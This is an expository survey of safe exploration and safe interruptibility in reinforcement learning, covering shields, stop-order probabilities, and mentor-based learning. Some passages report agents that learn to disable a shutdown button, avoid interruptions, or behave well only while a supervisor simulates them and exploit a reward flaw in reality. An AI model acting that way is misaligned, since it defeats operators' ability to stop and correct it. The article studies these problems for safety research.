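*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically builds the model for such a shield from a simulated grid world. In one example, which has a slippery path beside lava, the software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava and derives the shield once, before training. An engineer can adjust the threshold, but a threshold above zero no longer enforces a prohibition, because small risks add up over many decisions.

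### Ranking actions instead of listing them

Åslund and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. The learner ranks the actions in each state by estimated value, and each rank has its own probability. ε-greedy exploration is the special case in which every rank below the first has the same probability. If at most n actions in any state are unsafe, the designer lets the probabilities of the n lowest ranks fall to zero. In a grid with five possible moves and a straight cliff, only the fifth rank's probability has to fall to zero, and the learner can keep choosing at random among the other four ranks forever.

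The designer has to know n, which can require a lot of knowledge about the environment, as the paper acknowledges. If n is too small, the learner can still take an unsafe action in some state. If the cliff has a corner where two moves are fatal, n must be 2, and the learner also loses two harmless moves on every square far from the edge.

The method also relies on the estimates to rank the unsafe actions last. Before its first fall, the robot has no reason to rank "left" below "ahead". If the designer gave the lowest-ranked action probability zero from the first trip, the robot might exclude a useful action and keep the deadly one. Åslund and his co-authors instead decrease the probability gradually. Their convergence conditions require the learner to take every action infinitely often, so the robot falls infinitely often even though its chance of falling on a given visit tends to zero.

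They also offer a version that needs no count because it sets each action's probability from its estimated value. Very bad actions become very unlikely, but their probability never reaches zero.

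## Stop orders that must sometimes be ignored

Lists and shields cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen. For the rest, the manager can give an operator a button that stops the robot. But if the robot is still learning, each stop can also change what it learns.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The operator wants it to carry boxes, but half the time it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down and takes it inside, which earns it nothing. Trying to carry a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has an incentive to stay inside and sort. A more capable robot might learn to disable the shutdown button.

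Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the original task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. MIRI, a research institute Armstrong was associated with, describes this as one part of *corrigibility*, which means that a system helps its operators correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

### The probability that an order works

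Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. The robot has a *base policy*, which it follows when left alone, and an *interruption policy*, such as stopping or stepping back from an edge. When a stop order arrives, the robot switches to the interruption policy with probability θ and otherwise carries on. If the operator sends an order in state s with probability I(s), the robot follows

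> the interruption policy with probability θ I(s)
>
> the base policy with probability 1 − θ I(s)

The number θ is part of the robot's program. It is the probability that a button press works, not how often the operator presses the button.

Suppose θ = 1, so the robot obeys every stop order, and the operator presses the button every time the robot reaches a certain state. The robot then always follows the interruption policy there, and its estimates for all other actions in that state keep their initial values. Raising ε doesn't help, because the order overrides random moves too. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start θ below 1 and let it rise towards 1. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, also warn that an ε-greedy learner may fail to explore when something else can change its actions.

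Ignoring some stop orders is necessary only where orders come on nearly every visit to a state. If they come at random on half the visits, setting θ = 1 only halves the exploration probabilities, and their sum is still infinite. But the definition of *safe interruptibility* covers every possible pattern of orders, including one in which the operator never lets the robot act freely in some state.

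### Two small probabilities

Orseau and Armstrong call an interruptible policy *int-GLIE* if its base policy becomes greedy in the limit and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. This adapts the GLIE condition to a robot that doesn't always follow its base policy.

Suppose an order comes on every visit to a state with m actions. To try a given action at random, the robot must ignore the order, make a random move and draw that action. The probability is

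> (1 − θ) × ε × 1/m

These probabilities must add up to infinity over all visits, although both ε and 1 − θ go to zero. Since 1/n falls slowly enough, Orseau and Armstrong divide it equally between the two:

> ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

Here n is the number of visits to the state, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The product is cc′/(mn), and its sum over n is infinite.

Other ways of dividing it also work, but a robot that meets the condition must still ignore infinitely many orders if the interruption policy never takes some action and an order comes on every visit. This is because ε is at most 1, so the sum of 1 − θ is at least as large as the sum of ε(1 − θ), which must be infinite.

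### The number of ignored orders

With c′ = 1, the robot ignores the nth order with probability 1/√n. It certainly ignores the first order, and it ignores the hundredth with probability 10 per cent and the 10,000th with probability 1 per cent. Over the first 10,000 orders, the expected number that it ignores is

> 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10,000 ≈ 199

The robot learns little about neglected actions from most of the 199 stop orders it ignores. If c is also 1, it moves at random in only about ten of those cases and otherwise takes the action it already estimates to be best. If there are ten actions, it tries any given non-greedy one about once. Reducing c′ to 0.1 reduces the ignored orders to about 20, but the robot then tries that action in only about one run in ten. To try it at random 738 times, the number calculated earlier from Hoeffding's inequality, the robot would have to ignore at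 least 7,380 orders on average, even if it moved at random every time.

Suppose the operator orders the robot ahead on every visit to the strip beside the ledge. If c = c′ = 1 and "ahead" is always the greedy action, the robot still goes left and falls about five times in the first 10,000 visits, with a 99.4 per cent chance of falling at least once. Without the orders, the same exploration schedule would lead to about 99 falls, so the orders prevent roughly 95 per cent of them but don't enforce a ban on going left.

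Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule that depends on the time step t instead of visit counts:

> ε = c/ln t and θ = 1 − c′/ln t

Unlike c/t, this schedule works even for actions that take several random moves to reach. Because ln t grows more slowly than any positive power of t, the product of any fixed number of these probabilities still sums to infinity over time. But θ rises very slowly. With c′ = 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of orders at step one million, and doesn't get down to 1 per cent until about step 3 × 10⁴³.

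The ideal agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed to succeed in every computable deterministic environment would need an even slower schedule. At step t, it starts exploring with probability 1/t and continues for about ln t steps. It has to complete long stretches of exploration without interruption, which would require θ = 1 − 1/ln ln t. Orseau and Armstrong call this "unsatisfyingly slow", and at step one million such an agent would ignore about 38 per cent of orders. They prove that if the agent starts exploring more often, with a probability of about 1/(2√t), θ can rise as 1 − 1/ln t, which lets the agent obey more reliably.

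### Why the update rule matters

Safe interruptibility depends on how a learner updates its estimates, as well as on trying every action infinitely often. Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside and a stop order shuts it down. Q-learning updates its estimate for going outside using the value of the best action there, carrying a box, and treats the shutdown as a separate action with its own value. Under an int-GLIE policy, its estimates therefore converge to those of a robot that nobody interrupts. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, so the shutdown lowers its estimate for going outside.

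Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and γ = 0.5 to prove that Sarsa fails. In the first state, the robot can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state, where it can earn another 1 by moving back. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If stop orders in the second state force an action that earns nothing, and θ is at least 0.5, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, so it never receives another order.

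*Safe-Sarsa* corrects this with a small change to the update, drawing the next action from the base policy whether or not the robot takes that action. It then converges to the same values as Q-learning.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a test. A learner has to cross a tile where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped, unless it first makes a detour to a button that disables the interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't explain the difference, because a method that works like Safe-Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. In their smaller version of the test, Q-learning and this method left the button alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an *evolution strategy*, which searches for whole policies that earn the most reward,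 headed for it.

Langlois and Everitt also tested the evolution strategy with a supervisor who simulates the learner's policy before letting it do a real task. If the policy exploits a flaw in the reward during the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable, despite the lower reward, because it reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

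However, ignoring interruptions can also lead to worse results. In another test, a learner can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. The learners that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because in both tests they ignored the later changes to their actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the random moves as part of the environment, while still treating stop orders as changes to the learner's actions.

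### Several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though nobody ever interrupts it, and Adam can no longer brake safely when it snows.

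When several learners adapt to one another, they may not converge to an optimal policy even without interruptions, so El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require what they call *dynamic safe interruptibility*. Every combination of actions must still occur infinitely often as θ goes to 1, and θ must not affect the update, given the current estimates, state and action.

Q-learners meet this standard if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two robots earn a reward when they choose the same aisle, and an operator keeps sending the second one to aisle B. Observing only its own actions, the first robot learns that aisle A earns almost nothing, though it would earn the full reward if the second robot were free to go there.

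El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by notifying every learner whenever any of them is interrupted and deleting that step from all their data. Deleting data can itself cause bias. For example, if the program deleted every step that led to a certain state, the learner would learn to treat that state as unreachable. They prove that the deletion is harmless under their model, in which the decision to interrupt comes before the action and doesn't depend on its result.

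More learners also make the exploration condition harder to meet, because some combinations require all of them to ignore orders and explore at the same moment. For k learners, the paper gives schedules in which ε and 1 − θ fall as one over the kth root of n. The probability of such a combination is then of order 1/n², which has a finite sum, so these schedules don't meet the condition. Schedules that use the 2kth root do meet it. Under these schedules, with two cars and constants of 1, each car would ignore about 1,330 of its first 10,000 orders, compared with 199 for a single robot. The paper's alternative schedule, based on ln t, also meets the condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that the schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every learner at every step, and they expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

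### Obeying sooner by exploring forever

Åslund and colleagues let θ rise much faster:

> θ = 1 − c′/n

With c′ close to 1, the robot ignores only about ten of the first 10,000 orders, and its chance of ignoring the 10,000th is one in 10,000. This works if the base policy never gives any action a probability of 0 or 1, even in the limit. Exploration then doesn't fade, so 1 − θ can fall as 1/n and the sum is still infinite.

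The drawback is that the robot never becomes fully greedy. Åslund and colleagues accept this because an attacker might trick a greedy robot into a state where no stop order can reach it, and a random move might get it out. For the robot to obey the ban on the strip as well, its base policy has to choose only from the permitted set.

### Always obeying

All these guarantees concern what the learner eventually learns and don't limit the harm it does before then. For Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong also assume a communicating environment, in which the robot can recover from any mistake. Yet they suggest using interruptions to take control of a robot whose behaviour may have irreversible consequences. If a stop order is the only thing keeping the robot from a fatal fall, ignoring it even once defeats its purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*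 (2026) calls for operators to be able to stop an AI agent "at any point", through mechanisms outside its reasoning. A stop order that works with probability θ < 1 doesn't give operators this ability.

The alternative is to set θ = 1 from the start and accept that the robot won't learn what would happen if it ignored the order. This does no harm at the ledge. It matters more in the warehouse if the robot can see the rain, because "outside in the rain" is then a separate state in which the robot receives a stop order on every visit. The robot never learns how much reward it would get for carrying a box in the rain, so Q-learning keeps using the initial value for that action. If that value is low, the robot may learn to stay inside.

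*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the learner into a virtual world when the operator presses the button. The real robot stops, but the learner keeps acting and collecting reward in the virtual world, so it doesn't learn that interruptions reduce its reward.

Always obeying can still distort learning in methods that use neural networks. In one experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), each episode ended when an expert pressed an emergency stop, with no penalty for the stop itself. The policy still learned to avoid interventions above all else, because ending the episode cut off all later reward, and its success rate collapsed. *SafeExplorer* (2026) examines learners whose training data include actions by a separate recovery policy, which takes over outside a safe region. These actions bias every on-policy update. The usual correction uses the ratio of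 an action's probabilities under the two policies, which is undefined when the recovery policy is deterministic.

Once learning ends, the robot's makers can set θ = 1 without losing anything, but an interruption can still affect a policy that has a memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated drones. While a supervisor flies the drone, the policy's memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and the risk of a collision rises after the policy regains control. The best design gave the policy information about the interruption, which reduced these later collisions by 74 per cent.

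## Judging an action's danger without taking it

An operator can press a stop button only after noticing the danger, and an engineer can forbid only actions that somebody has thought of. Suppose the robot moves to an old warehouse where parts of the floor can't bear its weight, and nobody knows which. If it can learn only from its own trials, it faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, because any untried stretch of floor might be the quickest route or might collapse. To do better, it can compare an untried action with similar ones that turned out to be safe, rely on a policy or model that somebody already trusts, or ask a person.

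### Working outwards from a safe setting

Suppose the robot carries a tall load and the engineer wants to raise its speed from the present setting, 0. On each run, a sensor measures the safety margin, which must stay at or above 0 or the load tips over. The engineer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 for each unit of speed. A measured margin s(x) at setting x then gives a lower limit for every other setting y:

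> s(y) ≥ s(x) − |y − x|

A margin of 2 measured at setting 0 certifies every setting up to 2. If the robot then runs at 2 and measures a margin of 0.5, the certified range extends to 2.5. If it measures 0, the search ends, because readings at other certified settings can't extend the range either. The margin at 1.5, for example, can then be at most 0.5, which again certifies settings only up to 2.

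Suppose the reading at 2 is 0.5 and the margin keeps falling by 0.5 per unit of speed, so that it reaches 0 at setting 3. The reading at 2.5 is 0.25, which certifies settings up to 2.75. The reading at 2.75 is 0.125, and each further step is half as long as the one before. The learner keeps getting closer to 3 without reaching it, so a real program stops once the steps are shorter than some tolerance.

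Suppose the load sways dangerously between settings 3 and 5 but becomes steady again beyond 5. The learner never finds this second safe region. A reading certifies a distant setting only if the margin is at least as large as the distance, and it then also certifies every setting in between. Since the settings between 3 and 5 are unsafe, no reading below 3 can certify a setting above 5. The robot would therefore stay near 3 even if it could safely run at 8.

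SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies this idea to noisy readings. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a band of uncertainty for each untested setting, and uses the lower edge of the band to certify settings as safe. For example, if a reading of 2 could be off by 0.3, SafeOpt certifies settings only up to 1.7 until further runs narrow the band. It tests certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the certified set.

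If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt keeps to safe settings with high probability and comes close to the best setting it can reach through certified steps, which may not be the best safe setting overall. In effect, the learner has a permitted set that starts small and grows, and every setting outside it has probability zero. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) say this line of work has succeeded in the real world but is limited to a few parameters and typically doesn't account for how one action affects the next state.

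### If the smoothness assumption is wrong

The certificates depend on the assumed rate of change. If the margin can actually fall by 2 per unit of speed, a reading of 2 at setting 0 guarantees safety only up to setting 1. The learner still considers setting 2 safe, where the margin could be −2. It gets no warning before trying that setting, because its reading at 0 is consistent with the assumed rate.

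If the engineer assumes a rate that is too high, the learner stays safe but takes shorter steps. With an assumed rate of 4, the learner can certify settings only up to 0.5 after the first reading. With perfect readings, the learner would still approach the same limit at 3, but with noisy readings and a minimum step length, it stops earlier. An engineer who is unsure of the rate can choose a high one and accept slower learning.

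Some quantities have no suitable rate. The height of the floor under the robot's wheels drops suddenly at the ledge, so readings taken a centimetre from the edge give no warning. The distance to the edge changes smoothly and gives a warning, but the robot needs a sensor to measure it. The similarity method works only if the engineer chooses a quantity that starts to change before the robot is in danger.

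Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that no method can avoid such an assumption if the learner must obey the constraint at every step. Their learner starts with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. This set must include the true next state. From the model, the learner calculates a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs from which it can stay safe under every transition the model allows. The calculation is much like the one behind a shield, except that the learner keeps improving the model with data from inside the zone.

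To enlarge the zone, the learner has to rule out some of the next states that the model allows for actions outside it. The learner never takes those actions, so it can rule these states out only if data from inside the zone limits what can happen outside, which requires some form of continuity. Without continuity, the zone would stay the same no matter how much data the learner collected inside it.

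Yang and colleagues turn this into a method called SEE, which alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and finding the least uncertain model for the current zone. The zone grows and the model improves until neither step changes anything. They report that on classic control tasks SEE enlarged the zone without violating a constraint and reached this end point within a few rounds. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the initial model does not rule out the environment's true behavior, and that the learner can start in any chosen state. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, so the practical version approximates it.

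### Getting back

An engineer can change a speed setting directly, but a robot exploring a weak floor has to drive from one place to another. Turchetta and colleagues extended the similarity method to problems like the robot's in 2016. According to Yang and colleagues, Turchetta's learner uses observations to gain statistical confidence that unvisited states are safe, and explores the part of the environment it can reach safely.

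The robot needs a certified route to its destination and another back or onwards, as well as a certified destination. Otherwise it may get stuck on a safe patch of floor surrounded by boards that aren't certified. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel introduced a return requirement, under which a learner explores only places it can probably get back from. On the old dock, this would keep the robot out of the parking bay, which is safe but has no permitted way out.

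Requiring that the learner can probably return still leaves a small risk on each excursion, and these risks add up over a long run. The requirement also excludes good actions that are irreversible. In "Heaven or Hell", neither action can be undone, so a learner that must be able to return takes neither and never reaches Heaven.

### Falling back on a policy that already works

When a company replaces an old control program, the old program often provides a slow but safe policy. The new learner can use its own policy as long as the old one could still take over in time. Wendl and colleagues base their SOOPER algorithm on this principle, though its constraint is a cost budget rather than a prohibition.

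Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the current episode to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the learner takes the proposed action and the old policy takes over afterwards. The forecast includes a penalty wherever the learner's model of the environment is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the old policy takes control.

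Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and we ignore discounting. The learner may take an action with a forecast cost of 5, because the total would be 9. It cannot take one with a forecast cost of 7, even if the true cost would be only 2 and the other 5 was added for uncertainty. As the model improves, the amount added for uncertainty shrinks and SOOPER interrupts the learner less often.

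The learner plans its policy in a simulator built from its own model. A simulated run ends when the old policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the old policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better on its own. A bonus for uncertain actions encourages it to collect data that improve the model, including data that make more policies provably safe.

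The safety theorem covers every episode with high probability, but its assumptions are demanding:

- The noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly at known rates.
- The learner's uncertainty bands contain the true dynamics.
- The old policy satisfies the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.
- The environment resets after each episode.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost over N episodes by roughly √N times a power of the *information gain*, which measures how much the learner can still learn from the data. The average loss per episode goes to zero if the information gain grows slowly enough.

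The experiments replace the ideal model with an ensemble of neural networks and use the disagreement between the networks as a stand-in for uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the tested program. In five simulated tasks, the dynamics differed from those used to train the old policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and it matched or beat the rewards of the other methods that also stayed within it. SOOPER also kept to the budget when balancing a pole using only camera images, and when the old policy came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

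One test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres and received a new command sixty times a second. The old policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the trained car earned roughly twice as much reward as the old policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. This is good evidence that a learner can improve its performance on real equipment without exceeding a cost limit. The car may still have touched a tyre, because a positive budget can allow some contact.

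Setting SOOPER's budget to zero would not turn it into a ban. The learner may act only if the total is strictly below the budget, and a total of non-negative amounts is never below zero. The old policy would therefore always stay in control, and the learner would never try anything. Wendl and colleagues say the remaining problems include handling constraints on particular states and learning from a single run without resets.

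### Learning from an expert's records

Sometimes no safe program is available, only records of a skilled person doing the job. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that experts often can't state the constraints they follow. A forklift driver, for example, may avoid a stretch of floor without being able to explain why. The learner in their paper receives the task reward but no cost signal.

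One approach estimates the probability that each step resembles the expert's behaviour, then multiplies these probabilities over the whole route. This can make the learner too cautious. If a route has a hundred steps, each with a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.37. A single unfamiliar step can rule out a route even if the learner could return to familiar ground immediately afterwards. The learner can also take too much risk, because a very high reward can outweigh a probability of one half.

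Papadopoulos and Vouros judge individual steps instead. Their SafeQIL algorithm estimates how likely each state is to appear in the expert's records. The learner receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. If an action's estimated value in an unfamiliar state exceeds a value taken from the closest state in the records, the algorithm also lowers that estimate. An unfamiliar shortcut with a large reward then looks less attractive to the learner, while a step back towards familiar states still looks useful.

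SafeQIL comes with a proof that unfamiliar actions rank no higher than demonstrated ones if the program can classify each state as simply safe or unsafe. The proof doesn't extend to the probabilities that the program estimates instead. SafeQIL trains on its own runs as well as the expert's, so it can enter dangerous states while still learning to avoid them. That makes it more suitable for training in a simulator than on the old dock. Records also leave gaps that more analysis can't fill. If the driver never used the north aisle, the floor there might be weak, or the driver might have had no deliveries there.

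### Asking a mentor

A person who is present can answer questions that the records leave open. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask for help from a *mentor*, such as a doctor who oversees a medical program or a driver who can take over a robotic car. At each step, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does the same.

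Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the *product* of the payoffs, since this is its chance of getting through the whole run:

> chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here T is the number of steps. The learner never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe, minus the learner's own chance.

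Most learning theory requires only that the *average* loss per step go to zero, which is far too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at each step of a T-step run is 1/√T. This risk goes to zero as T grows, and for a run of 10,000 steps it is 1 per cent. But the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret over the run to go to zero as T grows. A total risk of 1 per cent over 10,000 steps allows a risk of only about one in a million per step.

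The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action is right for one input, using it for a similar input reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The learner doesn't need to know the constant L, but it must be able to tell how far the current input is from earlier ones.

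This assumption plays the same role as the smoothness assumption in SafeOpt. But SafeOpt has to measure a safety margin at each setting it tries, while this learner never measures danger and learns only from what the mentor did.

### Why a mentor isn't enough in general

Even with local generalisation, if the share of steps on which a learner asks a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

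For the proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other becomes slightly risky towards the middle. Both are safe at the borders, so the learner can't use the safe action in one section to work out which is safe in the next, and it has to guess in any section where it has never asked for help.

Suppose the run has a million steps, the learner asks 1,000 times, there are 10,000 sections, and L = 1. The learner has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, or about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but over 450,000 steps the learner has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

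With a million sections instead of 10,000, local generalisation would limit the average risk of a wrong action to one in four million, and the learner would have a nearly 90 per cent chance of surviving even if it guessed every time. The proof therefore uses more sections than the learner has questions but fewer than there are steps, which is always possible when the share of questions goes to zero.

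### When the mentor's behaviour has a pattern

In this construction, the right action changes from section to section without any pattern. A real mentor is usually more predictable. Suppose the mentor slows the robot down whenever the load exceeds some weight that the robot doesn't know. The robot can then infer many other answers from an answer about one load. If the mentor slows it down for 35 kilograms, they will also slow it down for 40.

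Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The weight rules have a VC dimension of 1 because different rules can give either answer for a single load, but no rule slows the robot down for a lighter load and not for a heavier one.

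A finite VC dimension isn't enough by itself, because an adversary could always choose a load between the heaviest one known to be fine and the lightest one known to need slowing down. The learner would have to guess each time, and the gap would never close. The positive result also requires either inputs drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated or a class with finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes even such an adversary can force.

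The algorithm keeps a score for each candidate rule and consults the mentor at random times. If the mentor slows down for a weight of 35 kilograms, the score of the rule "slow down above 40 kilograms" falls. The algorithm then picks a rule at random, favoring those with higher scores, and checks which action that rule gives.

Before acting, the learner checks how familiar the situation is. If the rule proposes full speed with a load of 28 kilograms, the learner looks for the closest load for which the mentor chose full speed on one of these checks. It goes ahead if that load was 27.5 kilograms, but asks the mentor if it was 10 kilograms. A load of 28 kilograms for which the mentor slowed down doesn't count, because it provides no evidence that full speed is safe.

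The scores limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks go to zero as the run length T grows. The algorithm's settings depend on T, so a robot built for a million steps asks more questions in total than one built for 10,000. The proof doesn't show that the danger fades during any single run.

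### Mistakes that change what comes next

This model deals only with avoiding catastrophe. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend it to a learner that must also earn reward, in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by starting the mentor and the learner from the same state and comparing their total rewards, so a learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has enormous regret.

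They use the same two-part idea with different settings. For a run of a million steps where one number describes each state, the bounds give about 32 mistakes if we set L to 1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The familiarity check ensures that each mistake adds at most one in a thousand to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most about 3.2 per cent.

The algorithm needs no change to go from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues divide the lost reward into what the learner loses by taking worse actions in the states it visits and what it loses by visiting worse states than the mentor does. A wrong action leads to worse states only if it changes where the learner goes next. If the total chance of this is 3.2 per cent, and each step earns at most 1, the expected loss from it over a million steps is at most about 32,000. The average loss per step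 approaches zero as runs get longer.

As far as the authors know, this is the first such guarantee for an environment with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. It only bounds an average, so a learner that matches its mentor exactly in 97 of 100 runs and goes to Hell in the other three would satisfy a bound of 3.2 per cent.

The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers describe a state, because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole state space. The table uses the main term of the 2025 bound, again without constants.

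| Numbers that describe a state | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million | Length of run before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions is too high to guarantee that the learner saves the mentor any work. A real learner may need far fewer questions than the limit, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a robot that steers by camera. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting it with a set of existing records could greatly improve the bounds.

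The learner also never uses its own rewards, so nothing in the method helps it find a better route than the mentor's. Kosoy's earlier method, from 2019, can do better than its mentor in a finite environment. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, that learner takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take the same action there, so it never takes the quicker route if the mentor never does. If the mentor takes only safe actions, and takes the best one at least occasionally, the learner can eventually identify the best one. This requirement is a version of the infinite-visit condition in which the mentor, rather than the learner, tries the actions.

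### Exploring only through the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. In response, they designed Mentee, an agent without that guarantee. To explore, Mentee hands control to a mentor for one or more steps and learns from what happens. It never takes exploratory actions itself.

Mentee is a Bayesian agent with beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

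Nobody has to reduce an ε by hand in this schedule. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If its probability of handing over to the mentor always stayed above some fixed level, it would gain unlimited information, which is impossible. The probability of a handover therefore goes to zero. By then, Mentee can accurately predict what it would earn by following the mentor, so it eventually does at least as well. It can also do better, because it pursues reward directly instead of copying the mentor.

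In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, some squares held reward dispensers and others held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed three agents built to succeed in every environment, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of the steps.

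The theorem shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, those beliefs can be wrong, and Cohen and colleagues warn that poor generalisation could then lead to its destruction. On the old dock, it might conclude from a few sound boards that all of them are sound, and drive onto a rotten one to gain reward rather than to explore. The guarantee that Mentee will match the mentor wouldn't rule this out, because it too compares the two only from Mentee's present position.

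A designer could instead let Mentee act freely while the mentor vetoes dangerous moves. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise every danger as it arises, since it interferes less with the agent. But people also avoid dangers that they wouldn't recognise. A forklift driver may never perform a complicated sequence of turns that would topple a rack, because it would never occur to them, and might see nothing wrong when a robot begins it. A robot that follows the driver would avoid this danger even if the driver wouldn't have known to veto the turns.

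### A mentor who is wrong, inconsistent or busy

All these results measure the learner against its mentor, so they guarantee little when the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37 per cent, and a learner with a regret of 1 per cent has a chance of about 36 per cent. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

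The positive results from both Plaut papers also assume a mentor who always gives the same answer to the same input, according to some rule in a class that the learner knows. A tired supervisor who slows the robot down for 35 kilograms in the morning but not in the afternoon violates that assumption, as do two supervisors with different habits. An occasional wrong answer also affects similar inputs, because the familiarity check then treats them as safe and the learner stops asking about them.

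Answering questions also takes the mentor's time. In the most favourable row of the table, the learner asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or roughly 3 per cent of them. If each takes a minute, the mentor spends over 500 hours answering. Each answer also has to arrive before the robot acts. A robot at a shelf can wait a minute, but the race car sends sixty commands a second, so its mentor would have to be another program or a driver already holding the controls. The theory doesn't cover the case where the learner asks and nobody replies. The robot could then stop if it was safe to do so, but not if it was already sliding towards the ledge.

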